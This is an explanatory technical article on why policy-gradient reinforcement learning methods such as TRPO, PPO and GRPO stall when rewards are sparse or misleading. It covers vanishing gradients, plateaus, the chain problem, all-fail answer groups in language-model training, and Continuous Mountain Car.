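# Why policy-gradient methods get stuck when rewards are sparse or deceptive

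## Policy gradients, TRPO, and what sparse and deceptive rewards are

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that try out a rule for choosing actions, then use the results to estimate how to adjust the rule's parameters to earn more reward. Researchers use them to train simulated robots to walk and programs to play video games, and two of them, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), are standard tools. A known weakness of these methods is that training can stop improving long before the agent behaves well if rewards are rare, or if the easiest rewards to find lead the agent away from better behavior. Several mechanisms can cause this, and researchers tend to call all of them "local optima".

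### States, policies and returns

A small car sits in a valley between two hills, with a flag on top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive it straight up from the bottom, so the car has to back up the left slope first and gain speed on the way down. At each time step, the *state* $s$ is the car's position and velocity, and the *action* $a$ is a push left or right. In this example, the car earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the flag, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step.

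A *policy* $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. The *return* of an episode is its total discounted reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that reaches the flag after 100 steps gets a return of about 0.37, and one that takes 200 steps gets about 0.13. The goal of training is to raise $J(\theta)$, the expected return from the start.

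The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. If the expected return at the bottom of the valley is 0.10, and first pushing the car left raises it to 0.15, the push has an advantage of 0.05. The *visitation distribution* $d^\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$ measures how much time the policy spends in each state, with early steps counting for more. It sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it must be rescaled to be a probability distribution. If the car only rocks back and forth at the bottom, nearly all of its visitation is there and almost none is on the upper right slope.

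### The policy gradient theorem

The gradient of $J$ looks hard to compute, because a change in the policy also changes where the car goes. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that it has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$. The value of a state is $\sum_a \pi(a|s) Q^\pi(s,a)$, and differentiating it with the product rule gives one term for the change of policy in this state and another for the change in value of the next state. The next state's term splits in the same way, and so on through the episode. Adding up the policy-change terms, each weighted by the discounted chance of being in that state, gives the formula. An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient from the states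 its own policy visits.

The policy gradient can also use $A^\pi$ in place of $Q^\pi$. The action probabilities in a state always sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero, and subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state from $Q^\pi$ leaves the gradient unchanged.

The formula is easiest to read with two actions. Give each state its own parameter $\theta_s$ and let the car push right with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_s})$. Then

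$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_s} = d^\pi(s) \times p(1-p) \times \big[Q^\pi(s,\text{right}) - Q^\pi(s,\text{left})\big].$$

The visitation $d^\pi(s)$ is how often the car is in the state, $p(1-p)$ is how strongly the action probability responds to the parameter, and the bracket is how much better one action is than the other. With a visitation of 1, a probability of one half and a gap of 0.4, the derivative is 0.1. If the policy instead pushes left 999 times in 1,000, with the other values unchanged, the derivative drops to about 0.0004. If only the visitation changes, from 1 to 0.001, the derivative drops to 0.0001. If the car misses the flag whichever way it pushes, the bracket is zero and so is the derivative.

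Because the factors multiply, the whole gradient is near zero if any one of them is. A huge advantage in a state the car never enters adds nothing to the gradient. Plain gradient ascent moves the parameters by a fixed multiple of the gradient, so its updates are also near zero.

The $Q^\pi$ in the bracket is the expected return from taking an action and then following the *current* policy. Backing up the left slope helps only if the car then drives hard to the right. If the current policy doesn't do that, $Q^\pi$ is no higher for backing up than for other actions. The gradient can then be zero or even favour the wrong action, even when every factor in it is computed exactly.

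In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a batch of experience. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, it can average $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t$ over the steps in the batch, where $\hat A_t$ is an estimated advantage. REINFORCE, the simplest such method, uses the observed return instead of $\hat A_t$. The average includes only actions that the policy tried.

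### TRPO, step by step

A gradient gives the direction of a policy update but not its size. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) bases the step size on how much the step changes the policy's action probabilities. This change is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. One round of TRPO works as follows.

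1. **Collect episodes** with the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The batches are large: 50,000 simulation steps a round for a simulated swimmer and a million for a one-legged hopper.

2. **Estimate advantages.** The original version adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action and uses the total as an estimate of $Q$. A refinement by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trains a second network to predict $V$, computes the one-step errors $e_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and takes $\hat A_t = \sum_l (\gamma\lambda)^l e_{t+l}$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the observed return minus the prediction, which is noisy. Setting $\lambda = 0$ cuts the noise and leans entirely on the prediction, errors included.

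3. **Form the surrogate objective,** the batch average of $\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\hat A$. It estimates what a new policy would gain if it went on visiting the same states as the old one.

4. **Compute the natural gradient.** Let $g$ be the gradient of the surrogate and $F$ the Fisher matrix, which describes how fast the KL divergence grows as the parameters move. TRPO solves $Fx = g$ for the direction $x$, using about ten iterations of a method (conjugate gradient) that never has to write out $F$. Parameters to which the action probabilities are very sensitive move less, and insensitive ones move more.

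5. **Scale the step to the KL limit** $\delta$, by multiplying $x$ by $\beta = \sqrt{2\delta / x^\top F x}$. In the locomotion experiments $\delta$ was 0.01. For a policy that chooses between two actions at even odds, that allows a move from 50% to about 57%.

6. **Run a line search.** The scaling rests on approximations, so TRPO tries the full step and keeps shrinking it until the surrogate improves and the measured KL divergence is within the limit. Without this check, Schulman and colleagues found, an occasional oversized step wrecked the policy.

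The scaling in step 5 cancels out the size of the gradient $g$, because doubling $g$ doubles $x$ and halves $\beta$. A small gradient therefore still gives a full-length step, and if that gradient is mostly sampling noise, the step follows the noise. TRPO has no direction to move in only when every estimated advantage is zero.

### The monotonic-improvement bound

The theory behind TRPO is a lower bound on the return of a new policy $\tilde\pi$:

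$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a \tilde\pi(a|s)A^\pi(s,a) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute size. With the new policy's visitation $d^{\tilde\pi}$ in the middle term and no penalty, the relation would be an exact equality. The penalty pays for using the old visitation. Suppose the two policies choose differently with probability at most $\alpha$ in any state. The swap causes an error only where they have already parted earlier in the episode and then differ again, so the error shrinks like $\alpha^2$ while the possible gain shrinks like $\alpha$. For small enough steps the gain wins. And since standing still makes the right-hand side exactly $J(\pi)$, an algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side every round can never lose return.

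The steps TRPO actually takes are far outside the range where the theorem guarantees anything. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$. A step with a KL divergence of 0.01 in its most-changed state would carry a penalty of 396 $A_{\max}$, while the middle term could be at most about 20 $A_{\max}$. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit because the theoretical penalty made steps prohibitively small, limited the average KL divergence instead of the maximum, and left estimation error out of the theory. They reported that the practical algorithm tended to improve steadily.

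The more important limit here is that the guarantee only rules out getting worse, so a policy that never improves also satisfies it. A policy that still leaves the car at the bottom of the valley after every update is one example.

### PPO and DDPG

PPO aims at the same caution for less computation. Write $r_t(\theta)$ for the ratio of new to old probability of the action taken at step $t$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximized

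$$\hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

with 0.2 as the usual clip width. Take an action that had probability 0.10 and turned out better than average. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.12, and beyond that the sample contributes no further gradient. For an action that turned out worse than average, the cut-off is at 0.08. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided: if the ratio has moved in the harmful direction, the sample keeps its full weight and pulls the policy back. Nothing here forbids a larger change, since other samples can still carry the shared parameters past the cut-off.

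PPO takes ordinary gradient steps over several passes through each batch, without a Fisher matrix or line search. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. The same objective with no clip or penalty averaged −0.39. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, a 2018 study of how these algorithms behave in practice, explains that both TRPO and PPO need to limit policy updates because the surrogate's gradient predicts the true one only near the current policy.

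*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy that outputs a single action in each state. DDPG uses the gradient of a critic, a learned estimate of $Q$, to move that action toward higher estimated value. It learns from stored experience as well as new experience, and it explores only because the training procedure adds random noise to the actions.

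### Where exploration comes from

In their basic form, these algorithms have no procedure for searching, and TRPO and PPO try new actions only because their policies are random. For continuous actions, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and separate learned parameters set its spread. For discrete actions, a softmax turns the network's outputs into probabilities, none of which is exactly zero. Either way, the agent samples small variations on what it already does.

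This is a poor way for the car to find the flag, because random pushes to left and right mostly cancel. A policy that picks each direction with equal probability produces twenty left pushes in a row about once in a million tries. Lillicrap and colleagues therefore gave DDPG noise that is correlated from one step to the next, since their tasks involved bodies with inertia. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) judge that noise in the actions or parameters does not produce varied enough experience when reward is sparse. PPO has an optional bonus for keeping the policy random, but Schulman and colleagues left it out of their robot-control comparison. The spread of the Gaussian is also trained, so it can shrink before the car has reached the flag, which is one way TRPO and PPO lock in an early choice.

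### Sparse and deceptive rewards

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero, or constant, except in a few states that the agent seldom reaches. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) consider tasks where an agent must take hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Cho and Tran formally define a reward as sparse if, for every random policy, the probability of a positive reward over the states and actions the policy visits is above zero and at most some small $\epsilon$.

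That definition is convenient for proofs but a little too strong for general use, because "every policy" includes the best one. A task would not qualify if a good policy could stay at the goal and collect reward at each step, even if an untrained policy never found the goal. For learning, the relevant measure is how often the current policy receives reward. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) gives an example in a repeated auction where bids below 5 lose and earn nothing. The agent started with an average bid of 10, where informative rewards were plentiful. At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic method (a policy trained alongside a value estimate) improved, then fell to near-zero reward and stayed there until training ended. The reward function was the same throughout, but the later policy no longer received informative rewards from it.

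A reward is *deceptive* when local improvements lead away from the best policy. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this harder than sparsity because the agent does get feedback, but it is misleading. Their example is a robot searching a disaster area for survivors, where the reward is sparse because survivors are few. If the robot is also penalized for damage to itself, early exploration brings mostly penalties, so it learns to stop exploring. The Atari game *Pitfall* has the same structure, with 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms and small penalties for many ordinary actions. Standard agents learned to stand still or to pace back and forth near the start. A fuel penalty on every push can likewise teach the car in the valley to stay still.

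A reward can be deceptive without being sparse. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) describes two control tasks in which the agent receives a penalty at every step for its distance from a goal behind a barrier. Moving straight toward the goal reduces the penalty at first, but then the barrier blocks the agent.

### Plateau, saddle point, local optimum, attractor

A *stationary point* is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero. What surrounds the point decides what it does to learning.

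On a *plateau*, the gradient is near zero over a whole region, although better policies exist. The car that never gets near the flag is on a plateau, because small changes to its policy leave the return near zero. With Gaussian or softmax noise, the true gradient there is usually tiny but not quite zero, because some very unlikely sequence of pushes does reach the flag. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that REINFORCE without a baseline gives a gradient estimate of exactly zero when every return in the batch is zero.

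At a *saddle point*, the gradient is zero, but the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. *Ray Interference* (2019) analyzes an objective that is the sum of two components, $J_1$ and $J_2$, each running from 0 to 1, where progress on one interferes with progress on the other. The global optimum is where both are 1, and there is a saddle point wherever one is 1 and the other is 0. Learning gets past the saddle, but so slowly that on a graph of return against training time it looks permanently stuck. In the paper's equations, each component grows at a rate of about 0.06 when both are at 0.5, but when one is at 0.99 and the other at 0.01, the weaker one grows at only about 0.0001.

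A *local optimum* is a policy that no small parameter change improves, although a distant policy is better. Suppose the policy in the barrier example had a single parameter, which set how far to the side the agent tries to cross the barrier's line before turning toward the goal. At zero, the agent stops against the middle of the barrier. At a slightly larger value, it is still blocked and ends a little further from the goal. Only a value large enough to take it around the barrier's end gives a better result. An algorithm that starts at zero and takes small uphill steps therefore stays stuck, however much data it collects and however long it runs.

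An *attractor* is a point that a learning process comes back to from anywhere nearby. Attractors depend on the algorithm as much as on the return. Exact gradient ascent has attractors at optima, but an algorithm that uses biased estimates may settle elsewhere. Schulman and colleagues warn that bias can lead to "a poor solution that is not even a local optimum".

The literature has long tended to conflate local optima with other stationary points, such as saddles and plateaus. Sutton and colleagues announced convergence "to a locally optimal policy", but their theorem shows only that the gradient goes to zero, which is also true at a saddle. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual guarantee more carefully, as convergence to a stationary point. *Policy Search* (2013) counts any policy with a small enough gradient as an approximate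 local optimum, which includes policies on a plateau. Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025) write of "suboptimal local optima" in the opening sentence of *Policy Gradient with Tree Search*, but their theorem concerns undesirable stationary points, including the case where updates reach only the states that the policy visits.

The difference matters because true local optima are rarer than the phrase suggests. According to *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026), policy gradients converge to the best policy when the policy class is unrestricted and the starting states are varied enough, but restricted classes can have poor local optima. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that with one softmax parameter per state and action, the objective generally has no stationary points, because the best policy is approached only as parameters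 go to infinity. Yet softmax gradients become vanishingly small at bad policies that are nearly deterministic, which Agarwal and colleagues regard as a serious practical problem. An algorithm can therefore be stuck for any realistic length of time without being at a local optimum.

It is hard to tell from a learning curve alone whether a method is making slow or erratic progress or has reached a peak in the return, from which every small step leads down. In the TRPO experiments, a hopper could score −1 just by balancing on the spot. The older natural-gradient method, which uses a fixed penalty in place of the KL limit, never produced a gait that moved the hopper or the walker forward, even with its step size tuned. TRPO did, with the same kind of network and the same reward. The two methods differ only in how they set the length of a step, so the older method more likely failed because its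 progress was slow or erratic than because it had reached such a peak.

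## Why the gradient vanishes when reward is rarely reached

A policy that never reaches a rewarding state can have a gradient of zero, however far it is from the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues use this case to argue that a zero gradient is not evidence of a good policy. In the smallest example, which has two steps, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it pushes right twice, and any push to the left ends the episode. If it pushes right with probability $p$ at the first step and $q$ at the second, its expected undiscounted return is $J = pq$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is $q$, and the derivative with respect to $q$ is $p$.

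When $p$ and $q$ are both zero, both derivatives of the return are zero, although the best policy earns 1. When $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, the return is still zero, but the derivative with respect to $p$ is 1, so gradient ascent immediately raises $p$. The gradient therefore vanishes in this example only if the policy must change in two places before it earns anything.

With softmax and Gaussian policies, the true gradient is usually tiny but not exactly zero, and its size depends on how many right choices the reward requires.

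### The chain problem

Agarwal and colleagues analyze this on a chain of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{H+1}$. The agent starts in $s_0$, whose only action leads to $s_1$. In each of the $H$ states from $s_1$ to $s_H$, it has four actions, one of which moves it forward a state while the other three move it back a state. Once the agent reaches the last state, it stays there and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The discount factor is $H/(H+1)$, close enough to 1 that the distant reward still has a high value after discounting.

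When $H = 20$, always moving forward gives a return of about 7.5. An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random has about a one-in-a-trillion chance ($4^{-20}$) of making twenty forward moves in a row. It can also step back and recover, which helps a little. Its expected return, found by solving the value equations for the chain, is about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, and the derivative of the return with respect to the forward probability is below $3 \times 10^{-8}$ in every state. With a learning rate of 1, exact gradient ascent would need roughly 250,000 updates to raise the forward probabilities from 25% to 26%. The gradient shrinks by a factor of about three with each state added to the chain.

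Their Proposition 4.1 makes the general statement. If the forward probability is below 1/4 in every state, and no action has probability zero, then

$$\|\nabla^k J\| \le \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{H/4} \ \text{ for every } k \le \frac{H}{40\log(2H)} - 1, \qquad J^\star - J \ge \frac{H+1}{8} - \frac{(H+1)^2}{3^H}.$$

Here $J^\star$ is the best possible return and $\nabla^k J$ contains the derivatives of order $k$, so $k=1$ gives the gradient and $k=2$ the curvature. The condition on $k$ allows $k=1$ only when $H$ is at least $80\log(2H)$, or about 560. At that length the bound is about $10^{-67}$, while the policy's return is at least 70 below the best possible. The threshold of 560 comes from loose estimates in the proof, not from a change in the chain's behavior, and the same problem appears in the figures for $H = 20$.

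The condition on the forward probability is easy to meet. For any starting probabilities a designer fixes, there is a chain whose forward action in each state is the least likely of the four, and that action has a probability of at most 1/4.

The bound on higher derivatives matters because optimization theory's good methods for escaping saddle points rely on curvature. In the two-step example at $p = q = 0$, the gradient is zero but the mixed second derivative is 1. Raising both probabilities to 0.01 creates a slope of 0.01 in each, and the climb accelerates from there. In a simplified chain where any wrong action ends the episode, the undiscounted return is the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_H$, and each differentiation removes one factor. With $H = 20$ and every probability at 1/4, the slopes are $4^{-19}$ and the second derivatives are $4^{-18}$, or about $10^{-11}$. Derivatives of a useful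 size appear only at orders close to 20, which no practical optimizer computes. For the original chain, the proposition's bound applies to the second derivative once $H$ reaches about 900.

### A tiny gradient and an empty batch

Computing the exact gradient, discussed so far, requires knowing how the environment works. An algorithm that learns from episodes must instead estimate the gradient, and its estimate is usually exactly zero rather than tiny.

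Discounting by 20/21 is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1/21 at every step. Under this rule, the random agent on the chain with $H = 20$ reaches the reward in about one episode in four billion. A batch of 50,000 steps, the size Schulman and colleagues used for their simulated swimmer, holds about 2,400 episodes, so about one batch in 1.7 million would contain any reward. The gradient estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many batches equals the true gradient, but in practice almost every batch gives an estimate of zero and an extremely rare one gives a large value.

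Larger steps can make up for a tiny exact gradient, and the natural gradient avoids the slowdown altogether if it has exact advantages. Neither helps when every return in a batch is the same, because the batch then holds no information about which actions were better. Exact gradients can also be numerically unstable, as Agarwal and colleagues mention. Single-precision arithmetic, for example, rounds a number like $10^{-67}$ to zero.

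Cho and Tran proved a version that does not depend on a chain. Under their definition of sparsity, the length of the true gradient goes to zero as the probability of reward, $\epsilon$, goes to zero.

### When a small gradient does prove a good policy

A small gradient can also mean that the policy is nearly optimal and has little left to gain. Agarwal and colleagues give a condition that separates the two cases. Let $d^\star$ be the visitation distribution of an optimal policy, and define

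$$G(\pi) = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\, \max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

This is the largest gain that the gradient predicts from switching to another policy, when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Their *gradient domination* lemma, for a single starting distribution, is

$$J^\star - J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d^\star(s)}{d^\pi(s)} \times G(\pi).$$

The gap $J^\star - J(\pi)$ equals the sum of the advantages of the optimal policy's actions, measured under the current policy and weighted by $d^\star$. Replacing each advantage with the largest one in its state cannot decrease the sum. $G$ contains the same largest advantages but weights them by $d^\pi$, because the gradient depends on which states the current policy visits. Multiplying $G$ by the largest ratio of $d^\star$ to $d^\pi$ therefore gives an upper bound on the gap.

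That ratio, a *distribution mismatch coefficient*, is the largest value, over all states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state divided by how often the training distribution covers it. If it is 10 and $G$ is 0.001, the policy is within 0.01 of the best return. For the random agent on the chain with $H = 20$, the coefficient is about 1.5 billion and $G$ is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Their product is about 550, but no policy can earn more than 21 on this task, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues write that the coefficient grows as $4^H$. That rate fits unbroken runs of forward moves, but the rate is closer to $3^H$ for an agent that chooses uniformly and can recover from a step back.

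The lemma guarantees that a policy is good when the coefficient and $G$ are both small, but a policy with a large coefficient may still be good.

The lemma also holds when training episodes start from a distribution $\mu$ that may differ from the one of interest. The bound then uses the ratio of the optimal policy's visitation (rescaled to sum to one) to $\mu$, times $1/(1-\gamma)$. Starting every episode in $s_0$ makes this ratio infinite. Starting episodes in a uniformly random state of the 22-state chain reduces it to about 8, because some episodes then begin at or beside the reward. Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent on the action probabilities gets close to the best return in a number of updates that grows with the square of this ratio. They note that a suitable $\mu$ "circumvents the issues of strategic exploration". Choosing such a $\mu$ requires some idea of where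 a good policy would go, or the ability to start episodes anywhere.

### The chain is easy for other algorithms

The chain is not inherently hard. Agarwal and colleagues note that exploration algorithms such as E3 and R-MAX solve it with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. These algorithms record which actions they have tried in each state and plan routes to the state-action pairs they have tried least. R-MAX does this by assuming that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the maximum reward.

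On the 20-step chain, where every action always has the same effect, there are 80 combinations of state and action to try. E3 and R-MAX record which ones they have tried and can reach any of the others in at most about 20 moves along a known route, so they need fewer than 1,700 steps to try them all. A policy-gradient method keeps no such record, and after a million episodes without reward it is no more likely to try the far end of the chain than it was at the start. The success of E3 and R-MAX shows that the difficulty comes from lacking this record. But both algorithms need a countable list of states, which a robot with continuous joint angles doesn't have, so they don't remove the difficulty for the tasks where people use TRPO and PPO.

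A long wait for the reward is also not enough to cause the problem. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyzes a model of reaching in which an agent's movements add up to an endpoint that should land on a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the endpoint's initial error. Giving the reward only at the end of the movement does not cause this slowdown, though it delays the later stage in which the agent straightens its path.

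The result depends partly on how the model starts. Its initial spread of endpoints does not depend on the number of time steps, so a longer movement is no less likely to hit the target by chance. Movements also add up, so a later one can correct an earlier one. On the chain, by contrast, each extra state multiplies the odds against success. In both models, learning is slow when the starting policy rarely reaches the reward.

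### Training without a signal

Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration*, describe an algorithm's updates as a random walk through parameter space when it has nothing to learn from. They write each update as a drift along the true gradient plus random noise from sampling. Where the return is flat, the drift is close to zero, so the update is almost entirely noise.

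They illustrate this with TRPO on a sparse-reward version of the car in the valley, using a policy with just two parameters so that they could map the expected return. Most of the map is flat. Five runs of 1,000 updates each, started from a standard random initialization, wandered in the flat region. Runs with the same five random seeds converged when they started where the return had a slope. The algorithm and task were also the same, which is good evidence that the starting region made the difference.

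The paper also gives a formula for the chance that such a walk ever succeeds. In $d \ge 3$ dimensions, a random walk that starts at distance $R$ from the centre of a target region of radius $r$ ever reaches it with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^{d-2}.$$

With the target's centre two radii away, the formula gives 1/2 in three dimensions and 1/256 in ten. For the networks of over a thousand parameters that Morere and colleagues trained on the same task, it would give practically zero, which is too low because the formula treats the good policies as one small ball, whereas in a real network a great many parameter settings produce nearly the same behavior. In their benchmark experiments, a few TRPO runs found the reward quickly by chance, while others took very long. The formula also does not apply to the two-parameter map, because it needs at least three dimensions.

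If every reward is zero and the algorithm predicts zero, every estimated advantage is zero and the parameters don't change. This is a more basic problem for the account, which assumes that the noise is roughly the same size across parameter space. *PC-PG* (2020) includes a similar experiment, in which PPO trained in mazes with the reward fixed at zero. The share of the maze it visited stayed about the same over 10 million steps. An agent in that position keeps repeating its initial random behavior instead of drifting to new policies.

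Morere and colleagues' car received −1 at every time step, so all failed episodes had the same nonzero return. TRPO subtracted a simple linear prediction of the return. The wandering probably arose because this prediction was slightly off, which left small false advantages. TRPO rescales every policy update to its KL limit, so even small errors are enough to produce full-size updates.

Many versions of PPO amplify small errors in a similar way, because they divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. If a batch contains only errors of about 0.001, they become values of about 1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports this amplification in language models that had nearly mastered their training problems, but the same arithmetic applies to a policy that has learned nothing.

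A policy that gets no learning signal may stay the same or drift, depending on the details of the reward and the implementation. Drift is not obviously worse, since it occasionally moves the policy closer to behavior that earns reward, but it can also move the policy further away.

Direct measurements partly support the idea that the return surface is flat when reward is sparse. *Cliff Diving* (2022) plots how return changes along the gradient direction in a range of standard environments. The plots for sparse-reward environments were often flat, and some were extremely noisy. The Atari game *Freeway* was an exception. Its reward is sparse, but the agent had found a nearly optimal policy, and the plot looked like those of games with frequent rewards.

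### Language models and groups that all fail

The same problem now arises in training language models on questions with checkable answers. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) calls Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the de facto standard for this in models with billions of parameters. GRPO is a relative of PPO without a value network. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.38.

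If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) includes a proof that the reward part of the update for that question is then exactly zero. A group of eight right answers has the same effect, but there the model has little left to learn. For a model that answers correctly with probability $p$, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of a group without a signal as

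$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With groups of eight, that probability is under 1% when $p$ is one half, 92% when $p$ is 1%, and over 99% when $p$ is 0.1%. The true gradient also shrinks. According to *Goldilocks RL* (2026), its size is at most proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the upper bound for a question at 1% is about a fifth of the bound for one at 50%. Both problems from the chain example, the small gradient and the empty batch, therefore have counterparts here.

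Groups without a signal are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports them in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps on a set of mathematics problems, with eight answers per group. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, which would be expected if the model had mastered more of the problems. These figures include groups in which every answer succeeds as well as groups in which every answer fails, so they overstate how often sparse reward is the reason the signal is missing.

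Kaddour separately counted the groups in which every attempt at a prompt failed. A small transformer had to produce a sequence of eight binary symbols and received a reward only if the whole sequence was right. An untrained model succeeds about once in 256 attempts, so even with 32 attempts per prompt, roughly 90% of groups failed completely at the start of training.

In a related experiment, Kaddour varied the sequence length and compared GRPO and PPO with a new method, Target Policy Optimization (TPO). TPO turns the scores in a group into a target distribution over the sampled answers, then trains the model to match it. The table shows the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake after training with 100 prompts per update.

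| Sequence length | Chance of success at the start | TPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 8.6 | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 6.1 | 30.0 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.4 | 50.4 | over 95 |

TPO and GRPO made eight attempts per prompt, which yields about six successes in the first batch at length 7 and fewer than one at length 10. PPO made only one attempt per prompt. When Kaddour gave PPO the same total number of attempts, it still learned almost nothing at length 10.

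TPO learns no more from an all-fail group than GRPO does, because its target for such a group is the current policy. It must therefore outperform GRPO by making better use of the few groups that contain a success, so the lack of signal explains only part of GRPO's poor results at length 10. The same applies to a larger test, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter language model learned to solve graph-coloring puzzles from 16 attempts at each. GRPO's score stayed near zero for 300 steps, while TPO reached about 0.96 from the same starting model. TPO would also have failed if the starting model had never solved a puzzle.

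Larger groups are more likely to contain a success. On the eight-symbol task, GRPO's error fell from 19.4% with four attempts per prompt to 4.4% with 32, then rose slightly to 5.6% with 64. Kaddour cautions that group size also changes how strongly the update favors a lone success, so the improvement is not all due to having fewer groups with no successes.

Another of his tests suggests that all-fail groups affect training even though they contain no information about which answers are better. When he left out every group whose answers all received the same reward, GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. GRPO makes several passes over each batch, and its objective includes a penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the batch. By the later passes, other groups have moved the policy, and the penalty on the groups with identical rewards pulls it back, which apparently keeps training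 stable.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation across training checkpoints between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and relative performance ($r = -0.86$). This is weaker evidence about the cause, since a model that is worse for any reason will also fail every attempt on more problems.

This kind of training works on long written answers, even though random exploration does badly on a short chain, because the model is first pretrained on text. A model choosing uniformly from 50,000 possible tokens would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in $10^{94}$ tries. If pretraining raises the chance of a correct answer to 5%, a group of eight answers contains at least one correct one about a third of the time. In the terms of the gradient domination lemma, the pretrained model already visits many of the states that a good policy visits.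 Success on some questions can then raise the chance of success on others, because the same parameters produce all the answers.

A pretrained model that never succeeds has the same problem as the agent on the chain. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that gives more weight to hard questions, and the model solved more questions at least once with it than with GRPO. But under both methods, a question with no correct attempt contributes nothing to the gradient.

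Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for varied answers, and better assignment of credit to individual steps all failed to get training started. Training started when they added easier examples of the task to the training set, without changing the algorithm, and the model eventually solved the original hard problems.

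## Why a misleading reward sends the policy the wrong way

Unlike a sparse reward, a deceptive one can produce a gradient that is large and accurately estimated but leads away from the best policy, so collecting more data doesn't help. The standard small example is Continuous Mountain Car, which penalizes a car in a valley for using fuel.

### Continuous Mountain Car

The action $a$ is a push anywhere between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). Reaching the flag adds 100 to the reward, each step subtracts $0.1a^2$, and an episode ends at the flag or after 1,000 steps. A car that pushes at full throttle for a whole episode without reaching the flag scores −100, while one that stands still scores 0. A car that reaches the flag after 100 steps at full throttle scores 90, so the best policy is far better than standing still. But until the car first reaches the flag, pushing only lowers its total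 reward.

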